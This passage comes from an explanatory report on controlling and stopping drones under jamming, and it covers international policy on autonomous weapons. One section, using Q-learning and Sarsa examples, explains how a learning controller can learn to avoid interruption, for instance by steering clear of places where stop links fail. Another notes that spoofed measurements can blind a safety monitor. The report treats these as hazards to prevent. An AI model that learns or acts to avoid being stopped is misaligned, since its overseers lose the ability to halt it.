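Run-time assurance fails if the monitor gets the wrong measurements. A drone that has navigated by camera for 20 kilometres might be 200 metres from its estimated position, so its monitor would have to take control 244 metres before the boundary instead of 44. A spoofed satellite position could prevent the monitor from detecting the boundary at all. Checking the age of a permission is more robust, because it needs only a clock and the permission receiver.

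### Whether a drone can learn to avoid being stopped

Interrupting a controller while it is still learning can change what it learns. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses reward this way only when it is outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner wants it to fetch boxes.

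A drone that stops when its link fails could similarly learn to avoid places where the link often fails. Suppose it earns a reward of 10 for reaching its destination through a valley, or 6 for getting there by a longer route. In the valley, the link fails half the time, forcing the drone to land and earn nothing. The valley route then earns 5 on average, so a drone whose training counts the forced landings will learn to take the longer route.

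Whether it counts them depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target, which is the reward r just received plus the value of what comes next:

Q-learning target: r + γ · max Q(s′, b), over all possible next actions b

Sarsa target: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action actually taken

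Here s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the drone has entered the valley, where flying on is worth 10 and a forced landing is worth 0. Q-learning computes its target from the best available action, so with γ equal to 1 and no reward yet, the target is 10 even if the drone then has to land. Sarsa uses the action that followed, so its target is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, and its estimate settles around 5. A drone trained with Sarsa therefore avoids the valley, while one trained with Q-learning keeps flying through it despite the forced landings.

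Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense. In the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but it can with a small change, which is to calculate its target from the action the learner would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. They also showed that an idealised learner that no real computer could run can be made safely interruptible in a much wider class of environments if it explores enough.

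The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with every situation reachable from every other. It also assumes the learner keeps trying every action forever. Interruptions can become almost certain to take effect over time, but the increase must be slow enough to allow this exploration. Real drones meet none of these conditions exactly, because their positions and speeds vary continuously, their training ends after a limited number of steps, and a crash cannot be undone.

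How the designer records a stop also matters. The proof assumes that an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's action. If the training software instead records that the drone chose to fly on and the attempt ended with no reward, the stop looks like a hazard of the valley, and even Q-learning would learn to avoid it. A designer who wants the drone to be indifferent to link-loss stops should record them as forced landings or leave the interrupted steps out of the training data.

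The Zurich team trained Swift with proximal policy optimization. Like Sarsa, this method learns from the actions the current controller takes, so the Q-learning result does not apply to it. Training such a controller with random link-loss stops could teach it to stay near the transmitter or avoid valleys. That might suit an owner who wants the drone to stay within reach of orders, but it would be a side effect of training, and the owner would need to test for it.

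Swift's network stopped learning before its races. A controller like that cannot learn to avoid stops in service, though it may have learned to do so during training. Designers can prevent this by keeping the permission check outside the network and out of the training simulator, so that the network never trains on link-loss stops. They still have to test how the drone behaves when the recovery controller takes over.

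Safe interruptibility also does not ensure that a stop command reaches the drone. If a drone stops only on command and someone jams that command, it will keep flying even if it has not learned to avoid interruption.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires when communications fail

American policy on autonomous weapons once dealt explicitly with lost communications. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing and attacking new targets by themselves if their communications failed or became degraded. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected.

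The clause allowed a weapon to continue its attack after losing its link if a person had already selected the target. An FPV drone with target lock could therefore lose its link on the final approach and still hit the vehicle its pilot had marked. If jamming began before the pilot marked anything, the clause allowed the drone to fly on or return, but not to pick its own target.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive that January, omits the clause. The omission makes a limited difference because the new directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so senior officials must normally approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. The 2012 directive had a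 similar approval process for weapons that fell outside its clause. Both versions let the deputy secretary waive parts of the review in urgent cases.

The 2023 text no longer specifically requires designers to guard against a weapon that starts choosing targets because its link has failed. It covers that danger through a general duty to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The text still lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The Department of Defense adds that minimising failures means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

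Another provision comes closer to requiring a stop. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else end the attack or obtain further instructions from the operator. The 2012 version covered only time. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that adding area rules out weapons with no limits in time or geography.

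Once a jammed drone can no longer meet its limits, its only option is to end the attack, because it can't obtain new instructions. A drone that loses its link 12 seconds before hitting the right target, at the right time and in the right area, may continue. Checking the time limit requires only an onboard clock, which jamming doesn't affect. Checking the area limit requires the drone's position, so a drone whose satellite navigation is jammed may not detect that it has left the area.

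The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off. It does not specify that these procedures must work under jamming, although the weapon must function as expected against an enemy using realistic countermeasures. The requirement is clearer for operator-supervised weapons, which choose their own targets while a person watches. By definition, that person must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Since the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, a supervised weapon that a jammer can cut off from its supervisor does not clearly fit the definition.

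The 2023 text also made a physical off-switch less likely. The old directive let supervised weapons defend manned bases and vehicles without senior review, and the people there could walk over and shut down a faulty weapon by hand. According to Scharre, the new directive no longer requires people beside the weapon, which can be elsewhere on a network. Its supervisor may then have only a communications link, which jamming can cut if it uses radio. Scharre also notes that the required measures must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, where the old text said "ensure".

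A further revision may change these rules. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The 90 days ended in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December. The order also calls for military AI to be "steerable and controllable", and a drone that stops only on command would not meet that standard under jamming.

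### China's description of a weapon that cannot be terminated

In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, China defined an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon by five features. One is that it cannot be terminated once started. The others are that it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn in ways that go beyond human expectations.

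If a weapon needs all five features to count as unacceptable, the description covers very few drones, and even a drone that cannot be terminated could fall outside it. The late-2025 versions of the V2U, the small Russian attack drone whose wrecks had no modem, may have been impossible to call back after launch. But investigators have not shown that these drones learned during flight, and the drones appear to have looked for particular kinds of target.

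A drone with a command receiver is harder to classify because it can be stopped in normal conditions but not while someone is jamming it, and the paper does not settle whether termination has to work in combat. China's description of an "acceptable" weapon is stricter, since people must be able to suspend the weapon at any time. In the last few seconds of its flight, a jammed FPV drone on target lock can't be suspended, so it is then neither acceptable nor unacceptable by these two descriptions. A drone that stops when it loses its control signal comes much closer to being acceptable, because jamming would stop it too.

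### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

No treaty specifically requires an autonomous weapon to have an off-switch. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

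*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) reports that before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the expert group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

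The conference agreed on 21 November to spend two more years developing an instrument, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The expert group can recommend making it a binding protocol, but the mandate does not require one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one, noting that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

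Humanitarian law already applies to a jammed drone. Its users have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. If an enemy is likely to cut the link, a commander can't count on calling off the attack later and has to make those judgements before the drone loses contact. Those judgements are easier when a pilot has marked one vehicle than when the drone will choose a target itself, at a time and place nobody knows in advance.

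The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, but jamming makes that standard difficult to apply. If control means being able to intervene until impact, people lose control of even a target-lock drone when jamming begins, but they may keep it if control means choosing the target and setting limits before launch. Unless negotiators choose between these meanings, a state could claim that its weapon was under control because its stop command worked on a test range.

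The expert group's 2023 report recommends that states, where necessary, limit the types of target that a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Working drafts in the group have also included self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. A timer can enforce a limit on duration by deactivating the weapon, without any radio signal.

How well this protects people depends on the length of the limit. If a drone may search for 20 minutes and jamming cuts its link after two, it can keep searching for another 18. At 25 metres per second, it could cover 27 kilometres in that time and attack anything that fits its instructions. A limit of five seconds without a link would stop it within 125 metres, plus the distance it needs to land or fall. But an enemy could then stop it with a jammer, as with the Blaze interceptor, so an army is unlikely to accept such a limit voluntarily.
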